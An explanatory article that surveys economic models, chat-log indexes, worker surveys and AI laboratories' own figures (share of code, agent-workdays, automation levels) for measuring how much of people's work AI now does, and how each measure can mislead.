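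METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, works through a similar problem in measuring productivity. A software engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. Then AI doubles the speed of writing pull requests, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests a day. The original work would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. The new work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a gain of 50%.

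The true gain in value lies between the two estimates. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this in *Formal Uplift* for people who divide their time to get the most value from it, provided that doubling everything they produce doubles its value. The proof adapts a 1924 result about price indexes. It concerns the size of the gain and doesn't by itself apply to the question of who did the work. But anyone who publishes a human share could likewise report both versions, so that readers can see how much the choice of weights changes the result.

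The two versions can differ greatly. METR calls things people do only because AI has made them easy "Cadillac tasks". One of the two economists started building personal apps once an AI coding tool could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each would previously have taken him months, and he had built almost none, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. Weighted by the time they would once have taken, the apps would count for far more than the rest of his work.

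METR also notes in a footnote that there is no canonical way to divide work into tasks. This is a problem for productivity estimates and a worse one for a human share that a company might want to improve.

### Weak links

In some models, a few tasks that people still do can limit total output. The economist Michael Kremer developed the idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Economists now call such tasks weak links or bottlenecks.

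If the 40-hour job needs all four tasks in fixed proportions, an AI system that does the last two instantly cuts the time from 40 hours to 30. The worker can produce at most a third more, however good the AI system gets. If AI also took over the 10-hour task, the worker could at most double the output. The general formula is

output multiple = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ β)

where s is the share of time that AI speeds up, measured before AI, and β is how many times faster it makes that part.

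The effect of a speedup on output depends heavily on how easily people can substitute one task for another. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) calculates the effect of a fivefold speedup on tasks that took 10% of a person's time. Output rises by 8.7% if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, by 17.5% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, and by 40% if σ is 2.

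Jones and Tonetti use a weak-link model to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They find that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Under another definition, the same model and data imply that automation contributed nothing, because a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person. The switch itself therefore saves no money, and the gains come later as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they describe as "heroic" their step of asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had become automated and when.

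Researchers have applied the same reasoning to AI that does research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the most research that people can produce with unlimited computing power is

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where L is human research labor and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If α is 90% and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times what people could do alone. With fixed proportions, it is ten times. If AI learns the remaining tasks too slowly, those tasks account for more and more of the effective cost of research. A human share of cost could therefore climb toward 100% in a laboratory where AI did nearly everything.

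Economists disagree about which tasks will stay human. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers inverting matrices quickly while people decide which matrix to invert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking as the last weak link, and argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that is essential human oversight will hold back growth. It contrasts this with a 2025 model by Restrepo in which AI eventually takes over every bottleneck, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's skills.

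Workers can benefit when their tasks are the bottleneck in production. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb assume that a product's quality is the quality of its tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the others well, which makes the whole product worth more and can raise the worker's income. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add tasks up, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on each other in this way.

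Much depends on whether tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti point out that studies of capital and labor nearly always find an elasticity of substitution below 1, and the falling income share of computers fits that. Cunningham suspects that language models mostly speed up tasks people would otherwise skip, such as literature reviews, which makes those tasks substitutes. Both could be right at different scales. A factory can't replace quality control with more accounting, but an office worker can easily write one kind of memo instead of another. So σ may depend on how finely the work is divided into tasks.

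### Income and credit

The labor share in the task model measures how much of the economy's income workers receive. It helps answer the kind of question reviewed in *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), which covers research on how automation affects labor markets, wages, income shares and productivity. None of these models assigns credit, so they provide no rule for dividing it when neither the person nor the machine could have produced anything alone.

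Pay depends on how scarce people's work is as well as on how much of it they do. Suppose an AI system designs bridges and the law requires a licensed engineer to sign each design. If few engineers have licenses, they could collect most of the income from the designs, and labor's share would be close to 100%. If the government then licensed ten times as many engineers, their fees would fall and labor's share could drop sharply, even though the AI system would still design every bridge and an engineer would still sign each design.

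## Shares of tasks measured from chat logs and surveys

To apply a task model to a real workplace, economists need to know which tasks AI does there. At first they could only predict this from written descriptions of the work. Since 2025 they have also had surveys of workers and records of what people ask AI systems to do.

### Predictions from 2023

The 2023 exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues don't depend on whether anyone uses AI, so they can't measure a human share. The ratings also vary with the rater. GPT-4 produced one widely used set, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, cite a replication in which newer models following the same method gave notably different scores.

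Bick and colleagues also checked the ratings against a survey of American workers. The ratings explained about 5% of the variation in AI use between occupations when partly exposed tasks had a weight of zero, 40% with a weight of one half, and 50% with full weight. The ratings were least accurate for clerical work. Based on them, 54% of receptionists were predicted to use generative AI, but only 8% said they did. Privacy rules and rigid procedures may explain some of the gap.

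### What the Anthropic Economic Index counts

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports by the company that makes the Claude models. For the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) turned conversations into shares in four steps:

1. It sampled a million conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million transcripts from its API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to Claude. Both samples date from November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.
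2. A model matched each anonymized transcript to a task in O\*NET, such as modifying software to correct errors.
3. A model also labeled how the person and Claude had worked together, choosing among five types of interaction.
4. The company divided the number of conversations under each label by the total.

Conversations on Claude.ai covered more than 3,000 tasks, but the ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations, and fixing software errors alone accounted for 6%. About a third of conversations involved computer and mathematical tasks.

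These figures are shares of Claude use, not of work. They don't imply that AI does a third of all programming, because programmers who never use Claude don't appear in the logs. Failed attempts also count as much as successful ones. If Claude writes an unusable report and the user writes it by hand instead, the log still contains a conversation about writing a report.

### Automation and augmentation

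The index's five interaction types come closest to measuring a human share. Anthropic groups two as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, with minimal back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user might ask for an edited email and then tell Claude to make it more casual. In the other three, which count as augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude over several rounds, asks it to explain something, or gets feedback from it.

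In January 2025, 56% of conversations involved augmentation and 41% involved automation. By August, automation had overtaken augmentation, and Anthropic thought this might be because models had become more capable and users more experienced. Augmentation led again in the November data, by 52% to 45%.

The order depends on how Anthropic groups the types. Subtracting the directive share from the automated share leaves roughly 10 to 14 points for feedback loops in each period. Someone could reasonably call "make it more casual" a form of working together, and moving those conversations to augmentation gives the last row of this table:

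| Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automated | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Directive only | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| Augmented, with feedback loops included | 70% | 57% | 65% |

With the second grouping, automation never overtakes augmentation. The difference comes from relabeling in the definition, as with the exemption for AI outlines in the Authors Guild's certificate. Under both groupings, delegation rose until August and then fell partway back.

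Anthropic suggests that product changes may have caused the fall by encouraging people to stay involved. Between August and November it added file creation, memory that persists between conversations, and Skills, which lets users customize workflows. The company doesn't test this explanation against others.

Even if the features did cause the change, people may not have been doing more of the work. Suppose a user asks Claude for a budget in August, copies the answer into a spreadsheet, and spends an hour correcting it by hand. The log shows one request and one answer, so the conversation is labeled directive. In November Claude can create the spreadsheet itself, so the user stays in the chat and asks for six corrections. Because the log records only work that passes through the chat, the label changes to augmentation even though the user now does less.

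The figures also exclude anything that moves to another service. For example, 100 Claude.ai conversations split as in November would include 52 augmented, 45 automated and 3 unclassified. If a company uses a program to send 20 of the automated requests through the API instead, 80 conversations remain on Claude.ai and the augmented share rises from 52% to 65%, although nobody has taken work back from the AI. Anthropic reports API traffic separately, and most of it is automated, so readers need both figures.

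### Chat window or programming tool

By 2026 people were doing much of their work with Claude outside ordinary chats. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and Cowork, which people also use for longer jobs, can work for hours on one instruction. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the index's most recent edition, from June 2026, that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The edition's main text reports how much autonomy Claude had in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5, but doesn't update the split between automation and augmentation.

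Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared. The average gap was 0.37 points. About a third of the gap was because people use Claude Code for different tasks, and the rest was because they delegate more in Claude Code even for the same tasks. The choice of model doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only conversations with its Sonnet model.

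Blog posts are the clearest example. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

Thirteen messages usually take a person more effort than one, so some of the difference in human work is real. But the writer in Claude Code may have spent the morning on a detailed outline that Claude then read from a file, or may rewrite the post afterward in another program. The writer in the chat window may have typed "shorter" a dozen times. The number of prompts reflects how people steered the AI system, but without a provenance record for the rest of the work, it is a poor guide to how much of the post they wrote.

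### One long session or many short ones

Bick and colleagues give a formula for what a task's number of chats depends on:

chats about a task = share of all work × share of workers using AI for it × chats per use

Suppose writing reports and analyzing data each take up 10% of work, and half the workers on each task use AI. Report writers finish in one chat, while analysts open a new chat for each of their four charts. Data analysis then accounts for 80% of these chats and report writing for 20%. If the analysts instead make all four charts in one chat, the split becomes 50% each, although AI is no more or less involved in the work than before.

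Companies also use different units to count chatbot use. In the OpenAI data that Bick and colleagues use, each message a user sends to ChatGPT is a unit, while Anthropic counts a whole conversation as one. A blog post that takes 13 user messages in one conversation is therefore 13 units by OpenAI's method and one by Anthropic's. Microsoft also counts whole conversations, but divides each one equally among the activities it involves.

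No version adjusts for the size of the job. Anthropic's June figures imply that a typical conversation about building an app uses more than 15 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as one that produces an explanation, yet the two count equally in the shares. Weighting by tokens would fix this, but it would measure the AI system's effort rather than the person's.

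### Asking workers

Unlike chat logs, a survey can include people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues added questions about tasks to the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They ran it four times between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 respondents each time.

Asking each worker about thousands of tasks was impractical, so the survey first identified each respondent's occupation. It then showed them the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for that occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they regularly used generative AI for. The economists used the answers to calculate an adoption index for each task, which is the percentage of people doing the task who use AI for it.

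They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only one occupation in six and for no single task. Adoption is highest for reading documents to gather technical information, at 61%. It is nearly as high for preparing research reports, and zero for driving trucks.

Adoption is shallow mainly because people doing the same task make different choices about using AI. Some people use it for nearly all their work, while others with the same job don't use it at all. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises that only to 13%, but adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%.

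The economists suspect that people learn to use AI on one task and then apply the skill to others. Among users, those with at least six months' experience used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs. Early users may be keener on AI, so the economists also compared workers by how often people generally use AI for the workers' other tasks. Those results also suggest that the skill carries over, assuming keener workers don't end up with different tasks within the same broad occupation.

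An adoption index measures how many workers use AI, not how much of the work AI does. If 60% of researchers use AI to prepare reports, the human share of the reports could be close to 100%, or nearer 40% if AI does almost everything for those who use it. The index also depends on how finely O\*NET divides the work. If O\*NET split preparing a report into three tasks and researchers used AI only for drafting, adoption would be 60% for drafting and zero for the other two. The survey's results show this effect, since about 15% of occupations exceed 70% adoption although none of their tasks does.

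The index is not affected by the restructuring that distorts chat logs, because a researcher who gets help with reports gives the same answer whether the help came in one long session or twenty short ones, in a chat window or in Claude Code. The main weakness is that people may not notice AI built into their other software, which is why Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

### Editing, or preparing a report

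The survey also lets researchers check the task labels in chat logs. Bick and colleagues calculated each task's share of all AI use from their answers and compared it with data from three companies. Each row below is the largest task in one of the four sources:

| Share of AI use | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
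| Designing computer or information systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Directing an organization's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the companies' users, but the economists think much of it comes from how models label chats. An O\*NET task combines an activity with its purpose, and the model is given the text of a chat but usually not the user's occupation. When an economics professor asks for help with a dataset, the matching O\*NET task is researching a topic in the professor's field. A model is likely to label the chat as analyzing data, which O\*NET doesn't list as a task for economics professors.

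Many chats are therefore classified under generic task names. In OpenAI's data, editing accounts for more than 15% of use, although only 2.4% of workers have occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. The ten largest tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the companies' data and 22% in the survey.

The survey's figure of 0.1% greatly underestimates how often people use AI to edit, because respondents could choose only from the ten tasks on their screen, and few of them saw editing there. Earlier rounds of the same survey asked about basic activities instead, and writing ranked first, as it did in OpenAI's data. The task list can determine the result even when the people and their work are much the same.

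Broader categories increase agreement between companies' shares in some cases. When the economists merged the 332 tasks into nine groups, the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares rose from 0.38 to 0.94. The correlation between Anthropic's and Microsoft's shares stayed close to zero.

Even with a perfect classifier, researchers would have to choose whose task to record. *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft's study of its Copilot assistant, points out that the user and the AI may be doing different kinds of work in the same conversation. If someone asks how to clear a paper jam, the person is operating office equipment while the AI is giving technical advice. Microsoft therefore published separate scores for the user's goal and the AI's action. Only the second set describes what the AI did, so researchers measuring the human share would have to state which set they use.

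### Observed exposure

*Labor Market Impacts of AI*, published by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic in March 2026, combines predictions of which tasks AI could do with logs of Claude use. Its "observed exposure" score aims to measure how much of a job people already do with Claude. A job scores higher if AI could in theory do its tasks, if those tasks appear often in the work-related use recorded by the Economic Index, if that use is automated or goes through the API, and if the tasks make up more of the job.

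This improves on the 2023 ratings because the score can respond to what people do, but labeling errors also affect it. Bick and colleagues list the paper among studies whose occupation figures are built from chat labels, and they consider such figures likely to be inaccurate. Anthropic's June edition contains a sign of the problem. Managers made up 23% of the 9,700 Claude users in its linked survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for other things. But if a manager uses it to edit a memo, the session may raise the score of editors.

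A job's exposure score can also rise just because a firm moves work such as invoice processing from the chat window to the API, even if Claude handles the same invoices in the same way. Such a move usually does bring more automation, so API use is reasonable evidence of automation, but not proof. Because the data cover only one company's products, tasks that workers hand to ChatGPT don't count toward the score.

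People in the June survey reported that AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggested. Anthropic notes that the survey disproportionately reached heavy users, and that not everyone in an occupation does every task. The survey and observed exposure also measure different things, since AI may be able to do a task that nobody has given it.

### How much of a task AI does

None of these measures distinguishes a worker who asks AI for a title from one who asks it for the whole report. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults about this difference for ten common tasks from O\*NET, and Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports the answers. Ipsos had recruited its panel by randomly sampling addresses, so the sample should suffer less from self-selection than a panel of volunteers.

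Workers used AI for all ten tasks, but usually for only part of each one. Use was highest for designing computer systems or software, where 57% of the workers who do this task used AI and 10% had it do most or all of the work. For every other task, the share who had AI do most or all of the work was below 7%.

Those answers allow a rough estimate of the human share. If "most or all" means more than half the task, "part" means up to half, and each worker counts equally, then AI does between 5% and 34% of the work of designing systems and people do the other 66% to 95%. The range is wide because "part" could mean anything from a suggestion to half the task.

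Workers may also apply "all" and "part" differently. Across the AI-assisted tasks, they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. This is consistent with the finding that AI mostly does only part of a task. If a worker asks for a chart and pastes it untouched into a report, AI did all of the chart but only part of the report. The worker's answer then depends on whether the question is about the chart or the report.

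Survey results may also differ because of the wording and the choice of respondents. Epoch found that 39% of people who read work documents use AI for it, whereas 61% in the survey by Bick and colleagues used AI to read documents for technical information. Bick and colleagues asked only people in occupations where the task is among the ten most important. Their survey was earlier and AI use has been rising, so timing can't explain the gap.

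One worker in five also told Epoch that AI now did nearly all of some task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. A survey about workers' own effort could miss this change. If an analyst now gets figures from an AI system instead of a contractor, the analyst's own work stays the same, but the human share of the finished report falls.

### Reading the trends

A measure whose level is doubtful can still show real changes if its error stays constant. Anthropic's two groupings of interaction types give different answers on whether automation ever led, but both show it rising and falling at the same times. Bick and colleagues found that the ranking of tasks by adoption stayed fairly stable across their four survey rounds, with correlations of about 0.75, which would be unlikely if the answers were mostly noise.

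Keeping the definitions fixed is difficult, and the choice of week can also affect the results. Until June, each edition of the index used a seven-day sample. The new continuous data show that on April 14, just before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. August and November also fall at different points in the school year, so returning students could have caused some of the shift toward augmentation. But Anthropic found that the shift was broad across occupational groups and came mainly from people working through tasks, not from requests for explanations, which makes returning students less likely to be the main cause.

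The labels could also change if a newer model assigns them, as the exposure scores did. The company could check for this by having the old and new models label the same conversations and publishing both results. It could likewise publish results from both the old and new methods whenever it changes its sampling or its list of interaction types.

In October 2026 Epoch and Ipsos began a monthly survey that will repeat the same core questions each time. It differs from their earlier polls in small ways, such as asking about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that even these changes may affect what people report, so the October answers are a safer baseline for later months than the July answers.

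## Shares of code and research reported by AI laboratories

Software companies keep better records of their work than most employers. When engineers merge a change into the code they share with colleagues, the system stores every line and the account that submitted it. AI companies also log what their AI systems do, so they can estimate how much of the work AI does without relying on workers' memories. Several have published figures since 2025.

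### The percentage of code

In April 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that well over 30% of the code checked in at the company involved people accepting AI-suggested solutions. According to Chan and colleagues, AI was generating 50% of new code at Google by early 2026.

The two statements may measure different things. Suppose engineers check in ten changes of 100 lines each, and four of the changes include a 20-line suggestion from an AI tool. On a loose reading, 40% of that code "involves" AI suggestions, but AI generated only 8% of it.

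In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of merged code was over 80% in June 2026. The company's leaders had been quoting a figure above 90%, which also counts scripts and experimental code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, quotes a newer statement from November that Claude "authored" more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic.

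| Company and date | AI share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2025 | Well over 30% | Checked-in code that involved accepting AI suggestions |
| Google, early 2026 | 50% | New code |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 90% | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | More than 90% | Merged code |

Between June and November, the share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude didn't write fell from just under 20% to under 10%, so it may have halved. Comparing Anthropic's last two figures would suggest that nothing had changed over that period.

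### What counts as code

Suppose engineers at a laboratory merge 1,000 lines of code in a week. An AI system drafted 800 of them, and the engineers corrected 200 of those before merging. The engineers also had the system write another 1,000 lines of scripts, which they ran once and deleted.

| Counting rule | AI lines | All lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code, by who drafted it | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
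| Merged code and scripts | 1,800 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Merged code, corrected lines credited to people | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |

Corrections are the hardest part to record. If an engineer corrects a line by retyping it, the line counts as human work in a careful count. If she tells the AI system what is wrong and it retypes the line, the line counts as AI work. A team that switched from retyping to instructing the AI system for all 200 corrected lines would raise the AI share from 60% to 80%, although its engineers had found the same mistakes and decided on the same fixes.

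Trivial changes also count in full. If an agent (an AI system that carries out a job in many steps) renames a variable throughout 1,000 lines of old code and the engineers merge the result, the AI share of merged code rises from 80% of 1,000 lines to 90% of 2,000. Still, a line count does reflect who wrote the code, whereas the customs rulings assign a program to the country where someone compiled it.

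Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined whether Amodei's 90% prediction had come true at Anthropic, judging it by the code that staff committed to the relevant code repositories. Redwood also questioned how much a 90% share would raise productivity. If engineers wrote as many lines as before and AI added nine for each of theirs, the company would produce ten times as much code. Redwood expected a much smaller productivity gain, and guessed it was less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

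In a July note, METR (2026) derived a larger gain from a related figure, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR assumed that the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones, and found that all the standard economic models it considered implied that each researcher's total output more than doubled. In the model with an elasticity of substitution of 1, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding would produce 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much.

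The assumption about quality accounts for much of the difference. If half of the new lines are padding, useful code has risen only fourfold, and the same model gives a gain of exactly 2. Redwood also made its guess before the 2026 figures, when the tools were weaker. A company could help settle the matter by having engineers grade a sample of old and new changes without knowing which were which.

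A reader commenting on another Redwood Research post raised a different objection, that the fraction of work done by AI ignores how AI changes which work a company does. In the example of the deleted scripts, the engineers might have written only 50 lines without AI, in which case most of the lines didn't replace any human work. METR's "Cadillac tasks" cause the same problem for estimates of time saved.

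### Agent-workdays

OpenAI publishes a ratio as well as counts of code. In mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. In November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a new ratio of 5.7 from it. The calculation is:

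agent-workdays per human workday = (hours that all agents run ÷ 8) ÷ human workdays

A ratio of 3.1 therefore means 24.8 hours of agent time for each person's eight-hour day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that several agents can run at once, so no single AI system did three days of research in a day. The count also includes subagents, which other agents start. By this ratio, the human share of hours was 24% in August (1 ÷ 4.1) and 15% in November (1 ÷ 6.7).

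The ratio depends on how researchers organize their agents. Suppose a researcher works an eight-hour day and gives an agent a job that takes one hour of reading the project's files and then eight hours of work. One agent would run for nine hours. If four agents split the job, each has to read the files first, so their total running time rises to 12 hours.

| Arrangement | Agent-hours | Agent-workdays per human workday |
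|---|---|---|
| One agent does the job | 9 | 1.1 |
| Four agents do a quarter each | 12 | 1.5 |
| The same, with a fifth agent running for 3 hours to coordinate them | 15 | 1.9 |
| Four agents each do the whole job, and the researcher keeps one result | 36 | 4.5 |

If the finished work is the same in every row, the researcher has contributed the same amount each time, even though the human share of hours falls from 47% to 18%. Duplicate attempts can be worthwhile, since the best of four is often better than the first, but they don't reduce the researcher's own contribution.

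Faster chips would instead lower the ratio. If the single agent ran twice as fast, it would finish in 4.5 hours and the ratio would drop to 0.6, even though the agent had done the same work.

Waiting time could matter even more. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions at the company are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. At that rate, a ten-hour session would count as ten agent-hours if the company includes the wait and two if it doesn't. OpenAI also warns that its figures cover most, but not all, of its agents' use because its tools keep changing, so the ratio can rise when the company adds a tool to the count. OpenAI defines a "researcher" as any member of the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

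The ratio rose from below 1 to 5.7 in about half a year, probably because the company handed agents much more work. It would take an odd coincidence of duplicate runs and new tools to produce that rise otherwise. But the ratio can't distinguish an organization that delegates more from one that runs each job several times.

OpenAI also measures agent use in dollars. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. By November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If a researcher costs the company $2,500 a day, the human share of the combined cost is at most 81% for the median user, 26% at $7,000 of AI a day and 10% at $23,000.

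OpenAI valued AI use in the August figures at the prices it charges outside customers. The company sets these prices itself, as with transfer prices. If it halved them, the median researcher's human share of cost would rise from 81% to 89%, even if everyone worked as before.

### Automation levels

Anthropic has tried to measure who runs a task, which neither lines nor hours can show. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which in June 2026 proposed a standard list of the tasks in AI research along with six levels of automation:

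| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI gives lesser forms of help |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close direction, and people still make decisions and fit the pieces together |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously |

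Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude assigns the levels. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the procedure in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

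1. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in developing models.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI they used.
4. A separate copy of Claude, acting as grader, rated the level of automation.

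Using a second copy as grader should catch some careless mistakes, but both copies may share blind spots, and one likely blind spot is work that leaves no written trace. If two researchers design an experiment over lunch and one of them then types a short request to Claude, the records will make it look as if Claude worked from a high-level request. Anthropic could test for this by asking the researchers to rate a random sample of their own tasks and comparing the answers.

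The splitting problem from the task models also applies here, because the share depends on how the work is divided into categories. Suppose each of the 378 finest categories counted equally and Claude led 98 of them, or 26%. If 20 of those 98 were each split in two, Claude would lead 118 of 398, or 30%.

A scale with steps can also exaggerate a gradual change. Suppose AI's part in 26 tasks out of 100 grows from 45% to 55% in six months and stays the same in the others. If "most of the task" means more than half, the share of tasks that AI leads jumps from zero to 26%, while AI's average part in the work rises by only 2.6 percentage points. Customs produced the same kind of jump when it counted Honda's engine as either wholly North American or not North American at all. AI's average part in the work at Anthropic probably grew by much more than 2.6 points, because other measures of AI use rose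 quickly in 2026, but the 26% figure alone isn't enough to establish that.

The levels rank tasks by who is in charge, so converting them into a percentage of the work requires deciding what share of the work to credit to AI at each level. The 26% therefore does not mean that people did the other 74%. AI did large chunks of most of the remaining work, and people still supervised and approved the work in the 26%.

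OpenAI sorts its work with the same list of tasks but reports how often agents succeed. Udinmwen reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An overall success rate depends on the mix of tasks. If these were the only two kinds, the same agents would succeed 52% of the time when researchers delegated equal numbers of each, and 68% when they delegated four checks for every coding task.

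### Time, headcount, computing and spending

Four of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose come closest to a human share. One is researchers' time, which depends on how staff classify an hour spent with a coding agent. The other three are easier for a company to collect:

| Metric | What it might show | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | A company needs fewer people for the same research | Growth, or moving staff to a contractor |
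| How computing power is distributed | More of it goes to AI systems that do research | A larger training run, or new labels for projects |
| Capital share of research spending | Machines take more of the budget, people less | The price of chips, or researchers' pay |

Headcount can rise while the human share of work falls. Suppose a laboratory grows from 1,000 researchers to 1,500 while its agents go from 1 workday per human workday to 5.7. Headcount rises by half, but the human share of hours falls from 50% to 15%. Headcount has the advantage that outsiders can estimate it from public sources, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

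Competition for researchers can distort the capital share. If a laboratory spends $1.4 billion on computing and $600 million on research staff, the capital share is 70%. If rivals then bid up salaries until the same staff cost $1.2 billion, the share falls to 54%, and the laboratory looks less automated.

OpenAI's September report shows how computing figures depend on the categories used. In August the company restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, for security reasons. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by a further 59%. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Figures for Astra-class models alone would therefore have shown a steep fall, while the total barely changed. Anthropic, which reports how it splits computing power between safety and other research,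 warns that a small share for safety doesn't imply a small effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model.

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics in combination. For example, they would worry if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work. They also recommend staff surveys, which can provide information missing from payrolls and server logs. Anthropic (2025) had already surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people at length in August 2025. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect commercially sensitive figures, such as the capital share, in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals.

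### Who sets the direction

Pistillo and colleagues argue that counts of code and agent-workdays are no longer useful or soon won't be, because they are close to their limits or growing too fast to interpret. A company reporting that AI wrote 90% of its merged code can raise that figure by at most 10 percentage points, however much more work it gives to AI. The ratio of agent time to human time has no such ceiling, but it can become so large that readers can't tell from it who is running the research.

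Their example is the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which OpenAI solved in September 2026 by running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which would take a person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full time. If every agent ran throughout, the project used 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. At a hypothetical company where 1,000 researchers work 20 days a month, this project alone would add 5.5 to the month's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire figure for November.

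Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose tracking decisions. They divide the handover of AI research into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. They argue that companies have nearly finished handing over the work itself and have gone a long way toward handing over review. They divide decisions into direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization means approving steps whose consequences would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model.

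Counts of text are especially bad at capturing decisions, because a decision can be very short. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens its agents produced. That could mean people did the planning, but it could also mean agents chose each experiment in one sentence and then wrote thousands of lines of code to run it.

There is some evidence about work outside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people typically made most of the planning decisions (what to do) while Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). Whether a decision counts as planning or execution depends on who is classifying it. For example, a manager who wants an app would consider the choice of database part of execution, while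 the engineer who has to build the app would consider it part of planning.

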